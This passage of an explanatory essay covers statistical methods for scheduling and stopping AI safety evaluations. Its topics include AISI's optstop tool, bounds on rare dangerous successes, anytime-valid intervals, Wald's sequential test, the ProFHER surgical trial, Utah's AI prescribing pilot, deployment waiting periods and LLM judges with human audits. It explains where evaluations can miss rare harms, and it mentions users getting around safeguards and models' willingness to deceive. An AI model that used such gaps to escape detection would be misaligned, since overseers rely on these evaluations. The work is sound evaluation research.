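The tracking example assumes that uncertainty grows at a steady, known rate, but much of the change in AI comes in jumps, when a company releases a new model. Suppose a new model comes out once a year and adds 4 to the variance of a risk quantity that otherwise stays the same. With one measurement a year, the variance averages 0.83 if the evaluator measures immediately after each release, and 3.83 if the evaluator waits until the last quarter before the next one. If the variance grew by 1 each quarter instead, it would average 2.33 whichever quarter the evaluator chose. Testing should therefore be scheduled around releases rather than fixed dates, with additional tests for things that change between releases, such as users' methods of getting around safeguards.

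The size of the jumps is harder to estimate. ARMMAN had records of thousands of women and could pool those who behaved alike, but an AI evaluator may have only a handful of comparable releases. If eight observed jumps are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the 95% interval for their variance runs from 0.44 to 4.1 times the estimate. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than nine, while the growth rates of the fast and slow quantities in the example differ only by a factor of four. Even the general trend is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows four growth curves that fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

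A new release can also change several risk quantities at once, such as the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and its willingness to deceive. Neither the Whittle index nor the Gittins index accounts for such connections.

When growth rates are this uncertain, a simpler schedule may be safer. In the tracking example, alternation has an average variance only 4% higher than the fast, fast, slow cycle. If the quantity assumed to be slow grows as quickly as the fast one, that cycle is 23% worse than alternation. An evaluator who cannot tell a slow risk from a fast one loses little by testing both equally often.

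## When to stop repeating a test: the UK AI Security Institute's stopping rule

After choosing what to measure, an evaluator must decide how many runs to do. Most evaluations use a number fixed in advance, such as ten runs on each of 200 items, even if the score is clear after 300 runs. The tool optstop, which Pilditch of AISI described in August 2026, checks results as they arrive and stops the evaluation once the score is precise enough. It works with Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations.

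### Two levels and two rules

The model attempts each item several times. The tool can stop repeating a single item, or it can end a whole group and skip everything that remains in it. A group is a set of items whose overall score the evaluator wants, usually one model's results on one benchmark.

The main rule uses the credible interval, the range that contains the true score with a stated posterior probability (97% by default). Testing stops when

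upper end − lower end < δ,

where δ is a width that the evaluator chooses. A δ of 0.05 means that the score is known to within about 2.5 percentage points either way.

A single pass-or-fail item rarely produces an interval narrow enough to stop testing early. If a model passes an item ten times out of ten, the tool's formula gives an interval from about 75% to 100%, and narrowing it to less than 5 percentage points takes about 58 passes in a row. When each item has only ten runs, any reduction in runs therefore has to come from ending the whole group of items early.

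For the group, the tool uses a hierarchical model, which lets each item have its own pass rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. If θᵢ is the pass rate of item i, then

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ,

where μ is the level of a typical item, σ is the spread between items and zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The tool estimates μ, σ and all the θᵢ together, so an item that failed its only two runs gets a low estimate but not zero, because the other items also count as evidence. The group's score is the average of the θᵢ.

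The second rule, stabilisation, is a fallback for scores whose intervals would take too long to narrow to the target width. The tool fits a straight line to the last 15 interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat. At the default setting, this rule hardly ever applies. If the tool checks every ten runs, the interval width for a 50% pass rate levels off enough only after about 10,500 runs, when it is already below 0.05. Pilditch tested a setting 100 times looser, which cut the number of runs by 75–81% regardless of the target width. An evaluator who loosens the setting may therefore end up with a much wider interval than the target.

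### Nine settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The tool completed every run but recorded when it would have stopped, which allows the same kind of comparison as a replay. The WritingBench settings used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and varied the maximum length of its answers to produce low, middling and high scores:

| Setting | Scoring | Runs used, out of about 2,000 | Saved |
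|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Pass or fail | 318 | 84% |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | Pass or fail | 815 | 59% |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | Pass or fail | about 460 | 77% |
| WritingBench, 50 tokens | Grades 0–10 | about 490 | 75% |
| WritingBench, 500 tokens | Grades 0–10 | 857 | 57% |
| WritingBench, 5,000 tokens | Grades 0–10 | 152 | 92% |
| WritingBench, 50 tokens | Continuous | 54 | 97% |
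| WritingBench, 500 tokens | Continuous | 142 | 93% |
| WritingBench, 5,000 tokens | Continuous | 100 | 95% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The savings were largest with continuous scores because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

Much of the saving comes from the original plan having included more runs than needed. Pilditch also took the same numbers of runs in 100 random orders, without an adaptive rule. The average scores from these runs were within 0.017 of the full score for pass-or-fail items and within 0.003 for continuous ones. An evaluator who had planned fewer runs would have done about as well, but would have had to guess how many were enough, and that number ranged from 54 to 857. AISI acknowledges that the rule may save less when fewer runs are planned.

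In four of the nine settings, the tool would have stopped before the model had attempted every item. This does little harm to an estimate of the average, but in a safety evaluation each item may represent a different hazard. Stopping after 54 runs leaves at least 146 of the 200 items untested.

The experiment also left out long agentic tasks, where AISI most needs savings because one run can cost hundreds of dollars. All the tasks were questions or short pieces of writing. The lowest score was about 5%, so the experiment didn't test the tool's safeguard for rare successes, which operates below 1%.

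### Why rare successes are dangerous

Suppose a test counts a success when a model gives dangerous help. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A hundred clean runs are therefore still consistent with a rate of about 3%. At that rate, a user who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting the help at least once.

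Doctors use the same bound for side effects that a drug trial did not find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, because the bound covers only the events they could detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to safety benchmarks. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, which many benchmarks have. But 520 clean prompts are almost as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.1% as from one with a rate of 0.05% (the likelihood ratio is 0.77), so they barely distinguish the two. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends more discriminating tests rather than longer benchmarks.

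A rule based on precision makes the problem worse, because an interval narrows fastest when every result is the same. In a simple version with a single success rate, a flat prior and a δ of 0.05, the test stops after 68 failures in a row. A model with a 1% success rate has a 50% chance of producing such a run.

To guard against this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ when the estimated success rate is below 1%, which in effect lowers the target from 0.05 to 0.01. The simple version then needs 348 failures in a row to stop. A model with a 1% success rate has only a 3% chance of failing that many times in a row, but a model with a 0.2% success rate would still do so half the time.

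Pilditch tested the safeguard separately, on synthetic data with a true success rate of 0.65%:

| Caution factor | Runs before stopping, out of 2,000 | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (default) | 910 | 0.8% |

Tests with factors of 10 and 50 took 1,590 to 1,920 runs and were only slightly more accurate. However, the safeguard in this test operated whenever the estimate was below 10%, rather than the default 1%. If the tool compares the 2.7% estimate at run 120 with the default limit, the safeguard stays off and the test stops there. An evaluator looking for a rare capability should therefore raise the limit, as Pilditch did.

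The safeguard protects against missing rare successes but not rare failures. If a benchmark gives a point for each refusal, a model that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests scores near the top, where the safeguard does not apply and the tool stops early. Giving the point for each harmful answer instead makes these rare events count as successes, so the safeguard covers them. Even then, the group model cannot represent a pass rate below 0.25% for any item, so the tool is unsuitable for measuring failures that occur once in thousands of attempts.

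### The dispute over peeking

Looking at the results to decide whether to collect more is called optional stopping, or peeking, and it undermines classical error rates. Suppose a model's harm rate is exactly at a threshold, and the evaluator checks at ten equally spaced points whether a 95% interval excludes that threshold. The chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes it is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single check, and approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

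A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, only on the prior and the likelihood, which is the probability of the data at each possible rate. For three successes in 100 runs, the likelihood is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁹⁷ whether the evaluator planned 100 runs or planned to stop at the third success. Pilditch relies on this principle to justify repeated checks. The principle applies to the group model but, as he acknowledges, not strictly to single items, because the tool adjusts each item's prior to fit that item's results.

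De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that the principle guarantees less than it seems to. They were replying to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had simulated experiments that stopped once the odds between two hypotheses reached 10 to 1. The favored hypothesis was true in about ten out of eleven of those simulations. De Heide and Grünwald accept this result, but point out that Rouder drew the true values from the same prior he used in the analysis. When researchers choose a prior for convenience, results averaged over that prior may be a poor guide to the cases they care about.

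Their paper is about hypothesis tests, but the objection also applies to optstop. Its default prior assigns only about a 0.1% probability to a typical item having a success rate below 1%. A guarantee that averages over this prior therefore gives almost no weight to rare dangerous capabilities.

Pilditch's own simulation also found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. This is probably because the tool's interval describes the average pass rate of the items tested, while the simulation compared it with the average for the whole population from which those items came. The simulation used fixed numbers of runs, so peeking was not the cause. With ten runs per item and the simulated spread between items, the choice of items adds as much variance as the randomness of the runs. Leaving out that half of the variance should reduce coverage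 to about 82%, close to what Pilditch found. The interval is therefore reasonable for the score on a particular benchmark but too narrow for the wider set of requests that the benchmark samples.

### Intervals that allow peeking

The classical statistical solution is anytime-valid inference. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every run, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the evaluator can check the results after each run and stop for any reason. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, constructed such sequences for a model's benchmark score. They also tried several ways of choosing informative questions, but picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

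One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model's harm rate is at least 5%. The gambler starts with $1. Each safe answer multiplies the money by 1.05, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.05. If the harm rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1,

so the game is fair, and at any higher rate the gambler loses on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, however long it lasts. An evaluator who stops when the gambler has $20 can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the gambler's money at a given moment an e-value.

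It takes 62 safe answers in a row to reach $20, compared with 59 if the evaluator fixes the number in advance, so checking the results along the way requires only three more answers here. But one harmful answer wipes out almost all the money. Smaller bets lose less after a harmful answer but take longer to win, so practical methods adjust the bets or spread the money over many bet sizes. To get an interval, the evaluator runs the game for every possible rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

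*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide when to stop testing an AI agent before release. It bounds the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, so repeats of a known failure do not count against the gambler. This probability falls as testing uncovers more kinds of failure. A gambler who starts betting immediately would lose heavily on the early discoveries, so the method divides the money among gamblers who start at different times.

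Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. The probability of seeing a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and the method took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that it had fallen below 10%. In 97.3% of 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, the bound stayed above the true probability throughout the first 3,000 sessions, compared with the guaranteed 95%. Li and colleagues warn that the method does not account for how severe a failure would be, so a rare catastrophe counts the same as a rare nuisance.

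### Precision and the decision

Anytime-valid intervals remain valid when testers check the results during testing, but they do not determine when to stop. The stopping rule in optstop is based on how precise the score is, and that precision can be more or less than a decision requires.

Suppose a laboratory will add safeguards if a model can complete more than 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model's true rate is 30%. If the runs are independent, the 97% interval after 100 runs is about 20% to 40%. The model is clearly below the threshold, but a rule with a δ of 0.05 continues testing until about 1,580 runs.

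Now suppose the laboratory will block a topic if more than 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and 4% have been harmful so far. The same rule stops after about 290 runs, when the interval is 1.5% to 6.5%. The interval still includes the 5% threshold, so the laboratory does not know whether to block the topic. The rule uses more than five times as many runs on the question that is already settled as on this one.

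Pilditch recognises the difference between these aims and chose precision because many evaluations set out to describe a model, not to test a particular claim about it. An evaluator with a threshold can instead use the rule in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which stops testing when an anytime-valid interval lies entirely on one side of the permitted risk. The formula is simple but gives a wide interval, so with a limit of 5%, the rule needs about 1,220 clean answers to certify a model, compared with 62 for the all-or-nothing bet.

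Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, apply the same idea to rankings. Their method can test whether a particular model is among the best five of 15 without working out the full ranking. On six benchmarks, it needed 46–68% fewer model answers than an earlier anytime-valid ranking method. Inspect can accommodate such rules because it lets evaluators supply their own, as AISI's documentation explains in *Early Stopping*.

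A threshold rule needs a maximum budget or an indifference zone in case the true rate is close to the threshold. It also treats 95% confidence as enough regardless of how harmful a mistake would be or how much each run costs. The stopping rule must include both factors to determine whether another run is worth its price.

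## When to stop testing and decide: a surgical trial and the cost of delay

Another test is worth running if its expected benefit to the decision is greater than the price of the test plus whatever is lost while waiting for the result.

### Wald's two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the classic stopping rule during the Second World War, for inspecting military supplies. His sequential test compares two hypotheses, here that a model is dangerous and that it is safe. It tracks the likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is safe. The ratio starts at 1. The test from the opening section flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a flag multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.1 = 8 and a clear result multiplies it by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22.

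The evaluator chooses α, the acceptable chance of withholding a safe model, and β, the acceptable chance of releasing a dangerous one. Testing continues until the ratio reaches one of two boundaries:

withhold at (1 − β)/α, release at β/(1 − α).

If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or about 0.053. Two flags in a row bring the ratio to 64, and the evaluator withholds the model. Two clear results bring the ratio to 0.049, and the evaluator releases the model. After one flag and one clear result, the ratio is 1.8, so testing continues. The average number of tests is a little under three, whether the model is safe or dangerous, while a plan that fixes the number in advance needs six to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

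An evaluator who can measure the consequences of a wrong decision and of delay in the same units can calculate the stopping boundaries from them instead of choosing error rates.

### The release decision with a price on waiting

In the release example (+10 for a safe release, −60 for a dangerous one), suppose each test now costs 1, mostly because it holds up the release. Let p be the current probability of danger. Above the break-even point of 1/7, the evaluator would withhold the model without a test, and one test is worth

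9(1 − p) − 12p = 9 − 21p,

which is more than 1 when p is below 0.38. Below 1/7, the evaluator would release the model anyway, and one test is worth 49p − 1, which is more than 1 when p is above 0.04. One-step look-ahead therefore says to test between about 0.04 and 0.38, to release below that range and to withhold above it.

After a single flag, p is 0.67, and the one-step rule withholds the model. But the evaluator could also plan a series of further tests, abandoning it at the first flag and releasing the model only if every result is clear:

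| Maximum number of further tests | Expected gain from the release decision | Expected cost of testing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.43 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 1.73 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 1.98 | +0.14 |

The plan with three tests costs 1.73 on average, rather than 3, because most series end early. The second test takes place only 43% of the time and the third only 30%. Two further tests were enough to justify continuing when each test cost 0.5, but three are needed when each costs 1.

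With no limit on the number of tests, the full recursion gives boundaries of about 0.03 and 0.74. The lower boundary is close to the one-step rule's lower boundary, and the upper is nearly twice the one-step rule's upper boundary. The two rules differ less in value than in boundaries, because only about a quarter of first tests raise a flag. Starting from the prior of 0.2, the optimal rule has a net value of 4.71 and the one-step rule 4.57. The best fixed number of tests is two, which gives a net value of 4.0.

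This calculation assumes that repeated tests err independently. Suppose instead that, with probability s, further tests only repeat the first result, for instance because a harmless behavior of the model triggers the test every time. The plan with three tests then gains 2.11(1 − s) and costs 1 + 0.73(1 − s), so it costs more than it gains once s is above about 0.28. An evaluator who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the flag would recur for this kind of reason should withhold the model, as under the one-step rule, or use a different kind of test.

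Shared errors do more harm after a clear result. Two clear results lower the probability of danger to 0.012 if they are independent, but only to 0.053 if the second is a copy of the first. An evaluator who mistakes the copy for an independent result therefore releases a model that is more than four times as likely to be dangerous as they calculated.

### The ProFHER trial

Medical researchers have worked out this kind of rule in most detail, because a clinical trial has a known price per patient and often ends in a choice between two treatments. The ProFHER trial compared surgery with a sling for fractures of the upper arm near the shoulder. It had a fixed sample size, enrolled 250 patients at British hospitals between September 2008 and April 2011, and cost about £1.47 million. Forster, Brealey and colleagues later used its records to work out when a value-based rule would have stopped the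 trial (*Cost-effective clinical trial design*, 2021).

The rule comes from Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*. Patients enter in pairs, one for each treatment, and each pair yields a single figure for the net benefit of surgery:

X = λ × (difference in health) − (difference in treatment cost).

Health is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and λ is what the health service will pay for one, here £20,000. If the prior mean is μ₀ and carries as much weight as n₀ pairs, the estimate after n pairs is

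μₙ = (n₀μ₀ + X₁ + … + Xₙ) / (n₀ + n).

Forster and colleagues set μ₀ to zero and n₀ to 2, so the prior favoured neither treatment and the data soon outweighed it. Each further pair cost £4,080. The model compares this cost with the expected benefit to all future patients whose treatment will depend on the trial's result. This gives an upper and a lower boundary for the estimate μₙ, and the trial keeps recruiting while the estimate lies between them. As results accumulate, a further pair can shift the estimate less, so a smaller lead is enough to stop.

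With a check after every ten results, the rule would have stopped recruitment at 107 pairs instead of 125. The estimate at that point was −£1,110 per patient, in favour of the sling, and it would have been about −£1,810 once the remaining results had arrived. Forster and colleagues calculate that the trial would have reached the same conclusion with 36 fewer patients and saved about £73,000, or 5% of its cost. At the average pace of recruitment, it would have stopped four to five months earlier.

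In the complete trial, surgery cost £1,758 more per patient and produced 0.0101 fewer QALYs. The health difference was too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.13 to 0.11), but the interval for the extra cost was entirely above zero (£1,126 to £2,389). A rule based only on health would have given little reason to stop, since neither treatment was proving more effective. The value-based rule allowed the trial to stop because surgery was clearly more expensive and there was no sign that it was better.

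A single trial's result depends partly on chance, so Forster and colleagues also resampled its data 5,000 times. When they capped the trial at its original 125 pairs, the rule needed 73 on average, saved £210,000 and led to a recommendation for the sling in 91% of the resampled trials, compared with 96% when all 125 pairs were run. If the sling really is better by about £1,800 per patient, that five-point drop costs roughly £90 for every future patient, so the saving is worthwhile only if the recommendation determines treatment for fewer than about 2,300 people. The rule is still optimal on average under its own prior, but much larger differences are likely under that prior, so the rule stops too early when the true difference is modest.

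A short trial may also fail to persuade people. When the cap was 250 pairs, about 37% of the resampled trials stopped at the first check, with less than half of ProFHER's patients. About half of the surgeons who answered a later survey said that ProFHER had changed their practice, and Forster and colleagues doubt that such a small trial would have persuaded those surgeons. They also say that the model is unlikely to suit trials concerned mainly with safety, which is a reason to be careful about applying it to dangerous capabilities.

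So far, value-adaptive designs have been applied only to data from trials that had already finished. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* reviews three such applications, to ProFHER, to a trial of computer-based speech therapy after strokes and to a trial of hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand.

### Results still in the pipeline

ProFHER's investigators had to wait a year for the outcome that the model uses, and in that year they enrolled about 47 more pairs. When the stopping rule was met at 107 pairs, only 60 pairs had results. The model of Chick and colleagues therefore has three stages. The trial first recruits pairs before any results are available, then continues recruiting as results arrive, and finally stops recruiting and waits for the remaining results before anyone chooses a treatment.

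An evaluator who stops recruiting can therefore wait for the results already paid for before deciding. Those results will move the estimate, and the knowledge gradient's formula for a block of tests gives the typical size of the move. The value of stopping is the expected value of the best choice once they arrive, and another pair is worth recruiting only for what it adds to that value.

In the release example, a second test is worth 1.58 after one clear result, so at a cost of 1 the evaluator should start it. If the second test is already running, a third would add only 0.35, so the evaluator should wait for the second result before deciding whether to start a third.

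Pipeline results can also reverse the recommendation. In the resampled trials with a cap of 250 pairs, 16.5% stopped because the early results favoured surgery. In about six out of ten of these, the pipeline results then changed the recommendation to the sling. An evaluator who cancels further runs and announces a conclusion the same day, while a study of human users is still in progress, risks the same kind of reversal.

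If results take long enough to arrive, a trial finishes recruiting before there is anything to monitor. For example, a trial of drug-coated stents (small tubes that hold an artery open) recruited all 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed each for a year. Chick and colleagues show that the best design also depends on the prior. If the prior strongly favours one treatment, no trial is worth its cost. If it moderately favours one, the best design is a small trial of fixed size that finishes recruiting before any results arrive. Sequential monitoring is worthwhile when the prior is close to neutral.

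### What waiting costs an AI laboratory

A health service can roughly estimate the cost of a year's delay. When an AI laboratory delays a release, users go without its benefits and the laboratory may fall behind competitors, by an amount that depends on what those competitors do. Suppose half of the cost of 1 per test in the release example comes from falling behind. A law that made every laboratory wait equally would remove that half, and the one-step range for testing would widen slightly, from 0.04–0.38 to 0.03–0.40.

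Whether a release can be undone matters more. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If withdrawal limited the loss from a dangerous release to 15 instead of 60, the break-even probability would rise from 0.14 to 0.40. The laboratory would then release the model if it had only the prior of 0.2 to go on, and the first test would be worth 1.6 instead of 4.8.

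These inputs are the laboratory's own guesses. If it enters a delay cost of 2 per test, one clear result is enough for release, whereas an outsider who entered 1 would require a second test. It would be hard to show that the higher figure is wrong. This is the main argument for having someone else fix the boundaries in advance.

### Counting patients in Utah

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, which began in October 2026, reduces physician review after fixed numbers of patients. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

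The order of the stages makes sense as a testing plan because at the start, when the evaluator knows least, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. By the previous section's bound for clean records, 100 patients without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with up to 0.6%.

However, a rule that only counts prescriptions would treat a first hundred with no errors the same as a first hundred with four. Wald's test would also use what the physician finds. Suppose an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not, with a 5% chance of each wrong conclusion. Each correct prescription then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.96, and each wrong one by 5. Prior approval could end after 72 correct prescriptions with no errors, or after 111 correct ones with one error. Three errors among the first 48 prescriptions would end the pilot.

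People can intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, runs for 12 months and lets the company or the office's director amend the safety protocol if all parties sign, so tightening it by amendment needs the company's consent. Wald's rule would set the response in advance, but it has trouble with late results, such as a reaction to a treatment that appears weeks after the physician has marked the prescription as correct.

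### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a fixed waiting period. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company that had trained a new frontier model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. The wait restricts use inside the company and is meant mainly to slow self-improvement, so it is only partly a rule about testing.

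Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on laboratories to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

The alignment researcher annawang (2026) proposes something closer to a stopping rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. An AI company would file a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then test the model for a minimum number of days before using it internally for anything else. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving long tasks, memory or groups of agents, are harder to elicit quickly. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for one specific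 purpose.

An outsider can check a date far more easily than a posterior probability, and the date does not change when a competitor launches a product. When a wait is compulsory, the delay no longer counts against any particular test, so the evaluator should run every test that fits in that time and is worth its price. If each test in the release example takes two weeks, a 14-day wait leaves room for one, worth 4.8, and a 60-day wait leaves room for four, together worth 7.26 of a possible 8.

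But a laboratory that runs no tests for 60 days ends with the same probability of danger that it started with. And if every two weeks of delay really lowers net value by 1, four compulsory tests have a net value of 3.26, compared with 4.71 for the sequential rule, because the laboratory has to keep waiting after two clear results have settled the decision. A fixed wait can also end too soon, letting a laboratory go ahead on day 61 with one flag, one clear result and a probability of danger of 0.31.

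Most published criticism of the proposal is about speed, not testing. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the wait with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped pacing as a whole would gain more time, and his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are needed and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and because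 authoritarian states might build it first.

Anthropic's latest delay has both a minimum length and a condition for ending it. The company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve security, and The Straits Times reports that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. The minimum length leaves time for slow tests and late results, and the condition allows for a longer delay if the results are bad. Anthropic itself judges whether the condition has been met, so it remains an open question who should make that judgment.

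### Learning during a gradual release

So far the evaluator has either waited or released the model to everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the options in between. Sectors of an economy can adopt a new technology at different times while society learns about its risks. In their model, the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Companies that do not bear all of the damage will not choose the best path on their own.

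Utah's pilot follows the same logic, and every reviewed prescription is also a test. Ordinary use can reveal things that no test before release would, such as what patients leave out when they describe their symptoms.

The argument depends on damage growing with the scale of use. In the release example, suppose the laboratory first gives the model to a tenth of its users. If gains and losses both shrink to a tenth, this first step has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, a small expected loss in exchange for evidence that the laboratory cannot get in any other way. The damage from acne prescriptions probably scales like this. But if a single user with dangerous help could cause the whole loss of 60, the first step has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 60 = −11.2. Even perfect information is worth only 8 in this example, so nothing the laboratory could learn from the first users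 would justify giving them the model.

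## Combining cheap proxies with expensive studies: automated judges and laboratory trials

The tests that bear most directly on a risk question are often the slowest and most expensive. For example, researchers can test whether a model gives novices dangerous help by watching novices attempt laboratory work with it, but this takes months. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on proxies, which are cheap tests that measure something related to the quantity of interest. Multi-fidelity allocation combines many cheap tests with a few expensive ones, which are used to correct the cheap tests' results. Engineers use it when a detailed simulation is too slow to run thousands of times and a simplified one is fast but less accurate.

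### One estimate from two kinds of test

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a model's answers are harmful. An automated judge, which is another language model, scores m answers, and human experts read n of them chosen at random. The control-variate estimator combines the two:

estimate = human average on the n + β × (judge average on all m − judge average on the n).

Suppose the judge flags 9% of 2,000 answers as harmful. Experts read 100 of the 2,000 and find 10 harmful, while the judge flagged 12 of the same 100. The judge's higher flag rate on the 100 suggests that they include a larger share of harmful answers than the full set. With a weight β of 0.9, the estimated harmful share of all 2,000 answers is therefore 10% + 0.9 × (9% − 12%) = 7.3%.

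If the judge is too strict by the same amount everywhere, both of its averages rise equally and the estimate stays the same. The correction averages zero whatever errors the judge makes, so the estimate is unbiased even with a poor judge (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026, *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*). The saving depends on the costs and on the correlation ρ between the two kinds of result.

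With the best weight, which is ρ times the ratio of the human scores' standard deviation to the judge's, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m.

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

m/n = √( ρ² c_high / ((1 − ρ²) c_low) ),

where c_high and c_low are the costs of one expensive and one cheap test. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) also gives the resulting variance as a share of what the same money would achieve with expensive tests alone:

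( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ √(c_low/c_high) )².

If an expensive test costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the formulas give:

| Correlation | Cheap tests per expensive test | Variance at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 70 | 6% |

If the correlation between cheap and expensive test results is 0.9, an evaluator who could afford 100 expensive tests should run 83 of them and spend the rest of the budget on about 1,710 cheap ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a free proxy would lower the variance only to 75% of what it would be with expensive tests alone. If a human check costs 20 times as much as an automated judge's score, using the judge saves money only when the correlation between the two is above 0.43.

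### Accurate judges and rare harms

An accurate judge can still correlate poorly with the truth when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half of all answers are harmful, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.85 with the truth. If only 1% are harmful, the correlation falls to 0.36, because 85% of its flags are false alarms. When a true label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, adding the judge lowers the variance of the estimate to 37% of what the same budget would achieve with true labels alone in the first case, but only to 94% in the second.

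When harm is rare, such a judge is more useful for choosing which answers the experts read. Out of 10,000 answers with a harm rate of 1%, it would flag 585, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the experts can read 1,000 answers, the best plan is to read about 410 flagged and 590 unflagged answers, then weight the results from each group by its true size. The variance is then about 31% of what random reading would give for the same money. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe a similar technique, multi-fidelity importance sampling, in which a model that needs little compute finds the regions where failures are likely and a model that needs more compute measures the failure rate there.

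### How the judge-and-audit method works

*Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing the best of several configurations. An LLM judge scores every answer, and humans check only some of them.

They first prove that no method can reliably identify the better configuration from the judge's scores alone. Suppose humans would give one configuration an average of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the judge's scores for the two have exactly the same distribution. Swapping the two human averages would change nothing the evaluator sees, so any rule based only on judge scores, however many it collects, picks the worse configuration at least half the time in one of the two cases.

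Their algorithm decides whether to request a human check after receiving the judge's score. The most efficient probability of checking each kind of answer is proportional to the typical gap between human and judge scores. If the judge is typically wrong by 0.4 on medical questions and by 0.1 on travel questions, humans should check medical answers four times as often. The algorithm estimates the gaps from earlier checks and never lets the probability fall below a fixed minimum.

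The checked answers are then an unrepresentative sample, so the algorithm divides each correction by the probability of the check. With F as the judge's score, Y as the human's and π as the probability, a checked answer counts as

F + (Y − F)/π,

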